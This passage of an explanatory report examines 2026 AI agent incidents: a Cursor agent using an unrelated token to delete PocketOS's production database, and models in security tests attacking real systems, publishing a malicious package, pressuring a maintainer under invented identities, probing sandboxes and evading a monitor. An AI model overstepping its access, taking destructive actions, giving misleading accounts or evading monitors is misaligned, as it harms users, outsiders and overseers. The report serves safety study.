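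Amazon described later outages in a similar way. According to Nolan, an internal document in March 2026 first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of website and app failures, but someone removed the reference before the meeting where the document was to be discussed. Amazon said publicly that only one of those incidents had involved AI, and that the cause was a system that let an engineering team's error spread too far. This may be right, but it leaves out who or what made the first error.

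Deleting an environment and rebuilding it from its configuration is a common way to clear a fault in staging, where nobody depends on the system in the meantime. Kiro may have mistaken the live system for a staging environment. It may also have known the system was live and underestimated how long rebuilding would take, in which case it didn't misread anything. A log of what Kiro read and ran could show which happened, as the transcript did at Wisp, but Amazon's statement doesn't include any part of one.

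## Refused credentials and borrowed keys

A command sent to the wrong system does no damage if the service refuses the credential sent with it. But an agent trying to finish a task may treat the refusal as a fault to fix. On 24 April 2026, an agent that ran into a credential problem in staging found a different key and used it to delete the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms.

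### What a refusal leaves open

A refusal shows only that the service didn't accept this request with this credential. Web services put a numeric status code at the top of every reply. By convention, 401 means the service couldn't establish who was asking, and 403 means it could but doesn't allow the request. Neither code gives the reason, and some services send a different code instead. GitHub, for example, replies 404 ("not found") when someone without access asks for a private project, to avoid revealing that it exists.

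Refusals from Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's database, are even harder to interpret. According to Railway's *Public API*, a denied request returns the status code 200, which normally means success, and the refusal appears later in the reply. It is labeled `INTERNAL_SERVER_ERROR`, which Railway also uses for unexpected faults in its own software, so only the words "Not Authorized" distinguish the two. An agent that checks only the status code could mistake the refusal for success, and one that checks only the label could keep retrying as if the server had crashed.

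One error message can also have several causes. In *My API tokens return 'Unauthorized' even when created with workspace scope*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an anonymous user reported an error message with instructions to check that their token was valid and had access. Railway's support bot replied that the user's workspace was inactive, and that sending a token under the wrong header (a labelled line at the start of a request) would cause the same error. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, another user, jjao, got that message with a valid token whose scope was too narrow.

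Each cause calls for a different response:

| Reason for the refusal | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The key has expired | Ask its owner for a new one |
| The key belongs to another environment | Work out which environment the task is about, then correct the setting or ask for the right key |
| The request is wrong, for example because the key is under the wrong header | Correct the request and send it again with the same key |
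| The account is inactive | Tell the user, since another key for that account won't help |
| Nobody gave the key a permission that the task needs | Ask someone who can grant it |
| Somebody withheld the permission on purpose | Stop and report what it couldn't do |

The last two causes look identical to the agent. In both, the key lacks a permission, which somebody left out either by accident or on purpose. Sending the service more requests won't reveal which, so the agent needs to ask a person or check a written rule.

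A valid key with a wide scope would get past most of these refusals, so an agent that tries one and succeeds learns very little about why the first key failed. It also doesn't learn whether anyone allowed it to use the second one, because the service checks only the key.

In a case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, instead of asking the user, systematically searched environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. The reviewing model in Claude Code's auto mode blocks such searches because the tokens might be for a different task, but it allows standard ways of signing in. It also has to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Anthropic describes the case only in general terms, so it is unclear why the service refused the agent or whether it found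 a token that worked.

People are also tempted to use a broader credential when a narrow one is refused. In *API key with restricted scope?*, a Railway customer called pascal wanted a key limited to one project, which Railway calls a project token. A query using that token got the reply "Not Authorized", but the same query worked with a token for the whole account. Railway's staff couldn't reproduce the problem and twice suggested using an account token instead.

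The customer kept looking and found two causes. Project tokens need a different header, which the documentation didn't mention at the time, and they don't allow that particular query, even about a service within their scope. If pascal had followed the staff's advice, the refusal would have gone away, but the program would have had far more access than it needed.

### The PocketOS deletion

Most of what is known about the agent's steps comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. PocketOS was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it encountered what Crane calls a credential mismatch. He doesn't say which credential was involved or what error the agent saw. Without asking anyone, the agent decided to fix the problem by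 deleting a volume, Railway's term for a disk where a service stores its data.

The agent needed a token to do this, and it found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token so that PocketOS could add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which people reach its services. The agent then used `curl`, a program that sends web requests from the command line, to send Railway a single instruction:

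`volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")`

Railway's software deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation. It held the production database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

Deleting the volume also deleted its backups. Railway's *Backups* lists this as a limitation: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

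Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on the social network X within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. By then it was Saturday, and drivers had been arriving to pick up vehicles from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment service Stripe was still billing some newer customers whose accounts no longer existed in the restored database.

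Railway recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday and that Cooper said it took 30 minutes once the two were in contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) dates Crane's announcement to Monday, 27 April, perhaps because of a time zone difference.

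The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026, but reports often get the day wrong. Crane published his account on 25 April and wrote that the deletion had happened "yesterday afternoon". Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the date as "Friday, April 25, 2026", although 25 April was a Saturday, and Leib calls Sunday the day after the incident. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and AI Incident Database have the correct date.

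### The false beliefs behind it

When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If it did believe this before the deletion, it could have been wrong in either of two ways.

The simpler possibility is that the agent had the ID of a volume that only production used. The ID is a string of random-looking characters, and the command didn't name an environment.

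The other possibility is that staging and production shared the volume. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is that volume in one environment. In a support thread started by mattijsdp, *environmentId required input for volumeCreate but failing silently*, Railway's staff explained that a volume can exist outside any environment and that a customer can place instances of it in all of them. The agent might therefore have found the ID while looking at staging and correctly concluded that staging used the volume. But the command deletes the volume, not just one instance, so production's data could have been deleted too. The public accounts don't show which of these happened.

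A similar mistake is possible in Railway's dashboard. In *Does "Delete Service" remove a service from all environments*, the customer serendipity-sws had a staging environment that duplicated production. They wanted to remove an unused database from staging and first asked whether this would affect the live one. A Railway employee replied that the delete option in the service's settings affects only the environment on screen, while the one in the project's settings removes the service from every environment. The PocketOS agent could have asked the same question, and nothing in Crane's account suggests that the task was urgent.

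The agent also apparently believed that deleting a volume would fix a credential problem, which it sometimes can. The standard packaged version of PostgreSQL sets the database password only when it first starts with an empty volume. If somebody later changes the password in the project's settings, the database keeps the old one and refuses logins with the new one. Developers often fix this on a test system by deleting the volume and letting the database start again.

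This is a guess about what the agent had in mind, since Crane doesn't describe the mismatch in enough detail to confirm it. If the guess is right, the agent may have diagnosed the fault correctly but chosen a remedy that is safe only when nobody needs the data. Changing the password inside the database would have fixed the same fault without deleting anything.

Crane also had false beliefs. He thought the token could only manage domains, and wrote that he would never have stored it if he had known it could delete production volumes. He seems to have relied on backups without knowing that deleting the volume would delete them too, although Railway's documentation already warned of this in February. After the deletion, he believed the last three months of data might be gone for good. The users in the Gemini CLI and Replit cases also believed their data might be permanently lost.

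In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps separate copies at another site in case of disasters such as a data centre fire. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy Railway used for the recovery.

### What kind of key it was

Crane and Railway agree that the token allowed the deletion, but they disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer one. Crane wrote that Railway offers no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource, so every token is "effectively root", meaning it gives an administrator's full access. Abdelwahab says that Railway had narrower tokens and that this one was an account token, the widest kind. He concedes that the token creation page didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to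 create one gave more access than the work required.

The command that Crane published supports Railway's description. It sends the token under the header `Authorization: Bearer`, which Railway uses for account tokens, workspace tokens (which cover one team's projects) and tokens that users grant to outside applications. Project tokens, which have the narrowest access, go under `Project-Access-Token`. So PocketOS's token wasn't a project token, but the header doesn't show which of the other three kinds it was.

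Crane was wrong that Railway had no tokens limited to one environment. Before the deletion, Railway's *Public API Reference* described project tokens that work only in one environment of one project.

He was right about operations, however. The author of *Empty Pockets*, an article on the programming-disaster site The Daily WTF, went through the steps to create a project token and found no option to allow some actions and forbid others. The author concluded that even the narrowest token for changing web addresses in production could also delete production's volumes. The article doesn't report an attempted deletion, but the customers in mattijsdp's thread did use a project token to create a volume.

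This weakens Abdelwahab's claim that the right scope existed. The custom domains presumably belonged to the live service, so the narrowest suitable token would have been a project token for production. That token would have protected PocketOS's other projects and environments, but probably not the database that the agent deleted. A token limited to staging should have prevented the deletion, but it couldn't have managed production's domains. A safe token for this job would have been limited to domain changes, which Railway didn't offer.

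Railway had another weakness besides the type of token. Users had 48 hours to cancel a volume deletion made in the dashboard, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway's staff confirmed this to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, and Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

Railway now also has an authentication guide for AI agents, which advises them to choose the narrowest token that does the job. It lists project tokens among the options but tells the agent to send its token under the `Authorization: Bearer` header, without mentioning that project tokens need a different header. An agent that follows both pieces of advice will probably get the same refusal as pascal did. If it then tries an account token under the same header, the request will work, and the agent may conclude that it needed the wider access.

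### The agent's "confession"

In the best-known part of the case, the agent replied to Crane by quoting a rule, written in capitals, that it must never guess. It wrote that it had guessed anyway, had not checked whether environments shared the volume's ID and had not read Railway's documentation. It also quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, and noted that Crane had never asked it to delete anything. Crane presents this as the agent admitting "on the record" that it broke every safety rule it had.

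We can check some of this without trusting the agent. Crane knows what he asked for, and a full log of the run would show whether the agent looked up the volume or opened the documentation before the deletion. Crane also confirms that the rules match those in Cursor's standing instructions and in his own project, so the agent evidently had access to them when it wrote the reply. This doesn't show that it weighed the rules before the deletion and decided to break them. The rule about git doesn't strictly cover deleting a volume, though it might apply in spirit.

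The agent's statement about the guess is much weaker evidence, and it is the only part that would explain the deletion. When the agent wrote it, it knew that its task had been in staging and that the production data was gone. A model could infer from these two facts alone that it must have expected the deletion to stay in staging. The agent might well have written the same sentence if it had misread a label on the volume, or if it had never considered which environment the volume was in. These causes would need different remedies, because a clearer label might help an agent that misread the old one but not an agent that never looks.

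The Daily WTF goes further and argues that a language model can't explain its reasoning at all, because it only produces plausible text from the text it is given. The author writes that the right question would get it to confess to killing John F. Kennedy. This is a fair warning about trusting an agent's account of its motives, but it is too sweeping, because an agent with its own log in its context can often report correctly which commands it ran. Still, the accurate and invented parts of its account read alike.

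Fortune reported that the Replit agent, after deleting a database, admitted to running commands without authorisation and to "panicking" when it got empty results. It had run the commands without authorisation, but nobody can check the claim of panic against a log, and a person might write the same thing in an apology. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't roll back the database, so its readiness to take the blame was not evidence that the rest of its account was accurate.

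Research on how accurately agents describe their work gives further reason for caution. In Advani's tests, some agents falsely claimed success, even though whether an agent did something is usually easier to establish than why it did it. Anthropic's reviewing model got worse at catching overeager actions when it could read the agent's messages and the results of its commands as well as the commands. Anthropic thinks the longer text was harder to read and gave the agent's framing more influence. The test set had only 52 such actions. The researchers also added the messages and results at the same time, so the effect of the agent's explanations alone is unknown.

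Neither result directly measures how accurate an agent's explanation is when a user demands one after an accident. Such an explanation may be less accurate than an ordinary report, because the question implies that the agent did something wrong. Live Science cites earlier studies in which agents told users what would please them, and a full admission of guilt may be what most satisfies an angry user.

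Rerunning the agent would be a better way to find the cause than asking it. Someone with the PocketOS log could restart the agent many times from the moment before the deletion, much as Zhang and colleagues did for MIRAGE-Bench, but change one thing at a time. One set of runs could add a line to the context saying that the volume holds the production database. If the agent usually deleted the volume without this line and stopped when it was there, a false belief about the environment probably mattered. If it deleted the volume either way, the explanation it gave Crane would be wrong or at least incomplete.

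Nobody appears to have published such a test or the full log. When Leib and Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, neither had a statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Railway's account confirms the token and the command independently of Crane, but not what the agent read or wrote before sending it.

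## Real systems taken for simulated ones

Anthropic and the UK government have used such reruns to investigate several incidents from 2026 in which models taking security tests acted on real systems whose owners were not involved in the tests.

### A false statement in the prompt

Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July 2026. It had searched about 141,000 test runs after OpenAI reported that its own models had got into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, Anthropic ran the tests with an outside company, Irregular, and a misunderstanding between the two left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

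The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a target to retrieve hidden information. All four prompts described a fictional scenario and stated that the model had no internet access, but none specified which systems were part of the exercise. The table summarises the incidents as described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

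| Model | What it acted on | What it said about the target | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | Real, but part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The public repository for Python software, and a security company's database | Simulated | The session timed out |
| An internal research model | An unrelated company's systems | Set up for other players, on a replica of the internet | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
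| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | An outsider's machine | Part of the exercise | The model used up its text allowance |

Some of these actions did real damage. Opus 4.7 downloaded the company's user records and deleted an account. Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new software.

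The models made two separate claims, that a target was simulated and that it was part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but assumed it had agreed to take part, because the name matched and the exercise network could reach the website. The early Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, but in 87% of its reasoning passages it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise. It had accidentally cut off its intended target and tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the harness kept the run going.

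At first, it was reasonable for the models to think they were in a simulation. If a prompt rules out internet access and a website then loads, the site may well be a copy. But the prompt's false statement can't explain everything that followed, because the models later collected a great deal of evidence that the internet was real.

### How the models read the evidence

Anthropic first attributed the models' behavior to simple mistakes, but its September assessment attributed it to biased reasoning and recklessness. The assessment draws on the logs, questions that researchers asked the models partway through a run, and reruns from edited logs.

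In one test, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident in isolation. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence of a real system only three times, or after about 1% of its actions. It described 72% of the results as part of the simulation. For example, when the security companies' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors. It didn't address whether the other 27% were real.

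For the internal research model, the same comparison gave 66% and 31%. That model had spent a long time testing whether its internet was real and wrongly concluded that the internet was a sealed replica.

These gaps probably exaggerate the bias. The fresh copies saw each result without the earlier context, so they presumably had not seen the prompt's claim that there was no internet access. Even an unbiased reader who trusted that claim would have needed stronger evidence to conclude that a website was real. The researchers also asked the copies directly, whereas the original model had to raise the question itself.

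Mythos 5's answers changed over the run in a way that is harder to explain as a reasonable inference from a false prompt. Researchers paused the log at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. The figure had fallen to about 15% by its 250th action and was near zero when it published the package, about 1,150 actions later, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown in the meantime.

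Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when the researchers described its answer as a private note that operators wouldn't read (27%, compared with 13%). When it admitted a chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It then withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, but when challenged, it called this figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2%.

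Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. These detected signs that the internet was real during 19% of the actions for which Mythos 5 wrote that the internet was simulated. The tools' output can include made-up content, and Anthropic considers this result inconclusive on its own.

### Changing the facts, then rerunning the model

In the reruns, Anthropic tested more directly whether the belief affected what the model did by adding evidence that the systems were real when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the systems might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the plan about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence.

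A blunter statement worked better. When a tool result described the host as live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never published the package there. In 22% of these reruns, the model instead looked for a simulated place to publish it.

Reminders of the task's limits also worked, but their effect faded quickly. The researchers inserted a user message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when this message was the last thing it read, but in 40% when three of its own turns followed it.

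In reruns with no added information, Opus 4.7 acted on the real company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record that showed a long-established business made almost no difference (67%), which makes sense because the model already knew the company was real. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in most of those cases the model read data without changing anything. An operator's note forbidding access cut the rate to zero.

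A false belief about permission therefore probably contributed to the Opus 4.7 incident. However, the model questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns. When asked whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75% of the time, but when the researchers asked who had authorised it, it always answered that nobody had.

The internal research model's belief about whether its environment was real also affected whether it stopped. In the original run, it stopped after noticing a real company's name, but it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. It stopped every time when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, and never when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated.

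The model's pursuit of the task may have influenced that belief. In another rerun, the researchers gave it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. It left the real systems alone but always started looking for other targets that might be simulated. When the instructions instead let it end a broken task without penalty, it gave up in every rerun within four turns of losing its original target.

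### The British incident and its replay

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July. It had left internet access on so that agents could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

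In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. Some prompts contained an error that made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits, but agents also overstepped those limits in runs without the error.

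Mythos 5 didn't consistently believe that everything around it was fake. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes its reasoning that GitHub, which hosts the project, was "genuinely real", but the agent still treated two developers there as characters in the exercise. The institute wrote in August that it couldn't yet be certain how far the agent had believed this.

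Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then tested the question with a replay in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They started from the summary that had replaced the agent's older history just before it submitted the code. The original summary had called real people "personas", so the researchers first made its wording neutral. They then added as many as 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another model made up the tool results, so nothing reached the real internet.

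Adding clarifications did not change how often Mythos 5 attacked. With all 16 in place, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. But when the researchers asked it directly about the same situation, about four clarifications were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the exercise.

An explicit prohibition worked much better than the clarifications alone, which had not stopped the model in any run. When the summary contained all 16 clarifications and a section with instructions not to attack, the model continued attacking in three of 25 runs.

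This looks inconsistent with Anthropic's finding that one blunt statement kept Mythos 5 from publishing its package. Where the information appeared may explain the difference. Anthropic's statement was in the latest tool result, while the clarifications were in a summary that the model then worked from for many turns. It may also matter that Anthropic described a host as real, whereas the institute described a person as real, because Mythos 5 had sometimes accepted that a website was real without accepting that its users were.

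The tool results in the replay really were simulated, which is a weakness that is hard to avoid. If Mythos 5 noticed, it had some reason to disbelieve the clarifications. In a wider set of simulated tests, it said in fewer than 10% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so such suspicion probably doesn't explain an attack rate of 100%. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replay because it said its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs in the wider tests.

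### Mistaken beliefs and convenient ones

An agent can reach a mistaken belief by reasoning sensibly from poor evidence, in which case better evidence should correct both the belief and the action. A mistaken belief can also persist because it is convenient and allows the agent to carry on. The agent then explains away evidence against the belief, or keeps acting the same way even after admitting that it may be false.

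By Peng and colleagues' test for decision-critical records, whether the maintainer was real wasn't decision-critical for Mythos 5 in the British replay, because changing this information didn't change what the model did. The model's statements that the target was simulated therefore can't fully explain the attack, since it continued the attack when it had enough information to tell whether the target was real.

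Some of Mythos 5's arguments also seem to assume their conclusion. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it argued in 17% of its answers that a genuine exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. It was treating a reason not to attack as evidence that attacking was fine. In 90% of answers, it cited a file of instructions for Claude in the project as evidence, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was fake.

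Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of invalid argument like these, all supporting the idea that the maintainer was simulated. They see this as evidence of motivated reasoning, but it is fairly weak by itself, because someone who had made an honest mistake would also argue for only one side. Stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more often than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

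A simpler possibility is that the agent often didn't consider the question while working. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs that continued the attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In runs without such reasoning, the agent may not have acted on either a mistaken belief or a convenient one. A direct question makes the model think about harm, which could explain why its answers were better than its actions.

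Anthropic's comparison of models is further evidence that misleading information wasn't enough to cause the behaviour. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the GitHub attack in 83% of reruns from one point in the British log. Three other models did so in 0–13% of reruns under similar conditions. In the log of the package incident, Opus 5 declined the next step every time, while Mythos 5 declined only about 23% of the time. But Opus 5 almost always went ahead in the log of the internal research model, so it isn't reliably more cautious.

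A convenient belief can also mislead the agent's reviewers. One of Anthropic's monitoring models, which reads logs after the event, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the package incident. When the researchers removed the agent's reasoning and left the actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### How often models repeat the behaviour

Both organisations also built new simulated tests, with these results:

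| Model | Severely harmful act in a security exercise (Anthropic) | Attempt to leave the sandbox in a coding task (Anthropic) | Attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider (UK AISI) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | – |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | – |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | – |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
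| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | – | – | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 32% |

A sandbox is a closed environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. The second column covers Anthropic's coding tasks, which were impossible to complete without probing or crossing the sandbox's boundary, and is the closest of the three to ordinary programming work. The first column counts several kinds of harmful act, including faking an identity, while the last counts only the final stage of an attack. This may be why Opus 5 scores 31% in the first and 1% in the last.

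The rates don't measure how often this happens in normal use, because Anthropic's tests used a model that actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. The environments were also fake, and the models sometimes described them that way. In every security exercise with a severely harmful act, the model had described at least part of the situation as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors. This pattern could result from honest mistakes or from beliefs the model adopted because they were convenient.

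The improvement in newer models is also uncertain. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of the British runs that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as intended). Later Anthropic models suspected this much more often and may have behaved better because of it. Low attack rates can also reflect a lack of opportunity. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles, while the newer Anthropic models mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

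Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause in Mythos 5's training. Many training tasks use imitation websites, where a model that calls its surroundings simulated is right. In some faulty tasks with no proper solution, Anthropic found Mythos 5 using the claim that its surroundings were simulated to excuse reckless acts, such as paying with a colleague's card. The company had also left out some training tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish, partly because it feared they made the model lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. A version trained with more tasks of this kind had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released model, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

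### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026 a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the model's job was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Police found the tip marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

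The model wrote that it had seen someone matching the description near a street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect. MixNews' *Нейросеть Claude отправила полиции выдуманную информацию об убийстве* (2026) ("The neural network Claude sent police invented information about a murder") reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms.

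It is unclear what the model believed. Freedom Bunker's *Claude Calls The Cops* (2026), a partisan article, reports Anthropic's view that the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. If so, the model may have mistaken a live form for a practice one, or may never have considered who would read the tip.

UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip*, citing Ars Technica, reports a different explanation, that the model was told to stop before submitting forms but in several cases submitted them because it expected another confirmation page. That would be an ordinary mistake about what a button does, like the Wisp agent's mistake about a Prisma option. But this explanation may belong to a separate incident that Anthropic disclosed in the same report, in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping just before that step.

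## When agents check, ask or go ahead

An agent that isn't sure what a command will do can check first, ask someone, or run the command anyway. A single job may take hundreds of commands, so the agent can't check everything and has to decide which doubts are worth the time.

### When a check is worth its cost

Decision theory has a simple rule for this. Let p be the probability that the agent is wrong about the system, L the loss if it acts while wrong, and c the cost of a check that would reveal the mistake. Going ahead loses pL on average and checking costs c, so the agent should check when

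pL > c

Suppose an agent is about to empty the orders table in what it believes is the staging database, and there is a 2% chance that it is connected to production. Repairing production would take 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes, and confirming the address takes one minute. Going ahead without checking would lose 0.02 × 2,400 = 48 minutes on average, so the agent should check. If it only wanted to count the orders, using the wrong database might cause a minute of confusion, an average loss of about one second, so the agent should just run the query.

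For the deletion, checking is worthwhile when the probability of picking the wrong database, p, is above c/L = 1/2,400, or about 0.04%, so the agent should check even if it picks the wrong one only once in a thousand deletions (0.1%).

Real checks catch only a fraction d of mistakes, so a check is worth making when dpL > c. Reading the `.env` file might catch only half of the wrong connections, because the terminal can override the file, but it would still save 24 minutes on average for one minute's work. A check that passes whether or not the agent is right, such as listing a new folder through the same mistaken path, has a d of zero and wastes time.

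The rule also depends on good estimates of p and L. When a well-calibrated agent puts its chance of being wrong at 2%, it is wrong about 2% of the time. Suppose an agent puts the chance at 0.01% when the true figure is 2%. It calculates an average loss of 0.24 minutes, skips the one-minute check, and loses 48 minutes on average. An agent that overestimates its chance of being wrong loses much less time, because it only spends a minute on an unnecessary check.

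Many of the agents in earlier sections seem to have made no estimate. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the most common cause of failure was an unchecked assumption, which amounts to setting p at zero. The Wisp agent got L wrong instead. It correctly identified the environment as production but treated its command as read-only, and therefore harmless.

An operator can use an agent's track record, rather than its confidence, to decide when it should check. If agents choose the wrong database in more than one of every 2,400 deletions, a one-minute check before every deletion is worthwhile, however sure the agent is.

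### Keeping explicit probabilities

*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) uses a separate program, instead of the language model, to estimate p. The program stores a probability for each possible state of the system and updates these probabilities after every observation. The model receives the current probabilities, but not the log of earlier actions and results, and chooses the next action.

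Each update has two steps. Let b(s) be the current probability of state s, a the action the agent has just taken, and o what it then observed. The engine first predicts how the action may have changed the system:

b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a moves the system from state s to state s′. The engine then corrects the prediction using the observation:

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) b̄(s′) / Σₛ″ Z(o | s″, a) b̄(s″)

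Z(o | s′, a) is the probability of observing o if the system is now in state s′. The division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In the database example, the agent starts with a 2% probability that it is connected to production. It looks for an order placed within the last minute and finds one. Suppose such an order turns up 95% of the time in production and 5% of the time in staging, where automated tests sometimes place orders. Looking at orders doesn't change the connection, so the first step leaves the probabilities alone. The second step gives production a probability of

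(0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.28

The agent is still probably in staging, but going ahead with the deletion would now lose about 670 minutes on average. If the agent then opened a new terminal, which might load different settings, the prediction step would change the probabilities before the agent observed anything new.

Chattopadhayay and Halder tested the engine with GPT-4o on the Tiger problem, a standard puzzle about when to check before acting. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and correctly indicates where the tiger is 85% of the time. If an agent listens once and then opens the door that seems safe, the expected score from opening it is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points. If a second reading agrees with the first, the probability that the door is safe rises to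 97%, and the expected score from opening it rises to about 6.7.

In the experiment, agents began with one reading and could listen for more. The scores count later points slightly less than earlier ones.

| Agent | Safe door opened | Extra readings per attempt | Average score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Given only the latest reading | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.0 |
| Keeps a description of its belief in words | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.0 |
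| Belief-State Engine | 38 of 40 | 1.45 | 3.1 |
| Belief-State Engine, separate run | 21 of 25 | 1.28 | −9.2 |

Explicit probabilities clearly made GPT-4o listen more, but it is much less clear that they improved its results. In the separate run, which used the same prompt and settings, the agent opened the safe door 84% of the time, about the rate expected from opening a door after one reading. Chattopadhayay and Halder attribute the difference between the runs to GPT-4o's variability. They also write that the engine's score in the main run is clearly different from zero, but their 95% confidence interval, −4.4 to 8.2, includes zero.

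The second task was to break into a simulated network of six machines, each either vulnerable or secure, which gives 64 possible states. The agent that described its belief in words averaged 7.9, the engine −2.8 and the agent with no stored belief −5.4, but the uncertainty ranges overlap too much for there to be a clear winner. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that the engine improved scores on both tasks. It also mentions comparisons with six other methods and a repeat with an open model, but the researchers ran only two of the six comparisons and left out the repeat because of the cost.

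Using the engine on a real system would be harder, because somebody has to list the possible states and supply T and Z. Each yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so 30 such facts give over a billion. Approximate methods can handle larger problems, but they still need a model of the system. Any possibility that nobody listed has a probability of zero, and no observation can raise it. If the PocketOS agent had used such an engine, somebody would have had to list the possibility that staging and production shared a volume. The engine raises an alarm when an observation is impossible in every listed state, but "deletion permitted" would have been possible in most of them.

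### When only a person knows the answer

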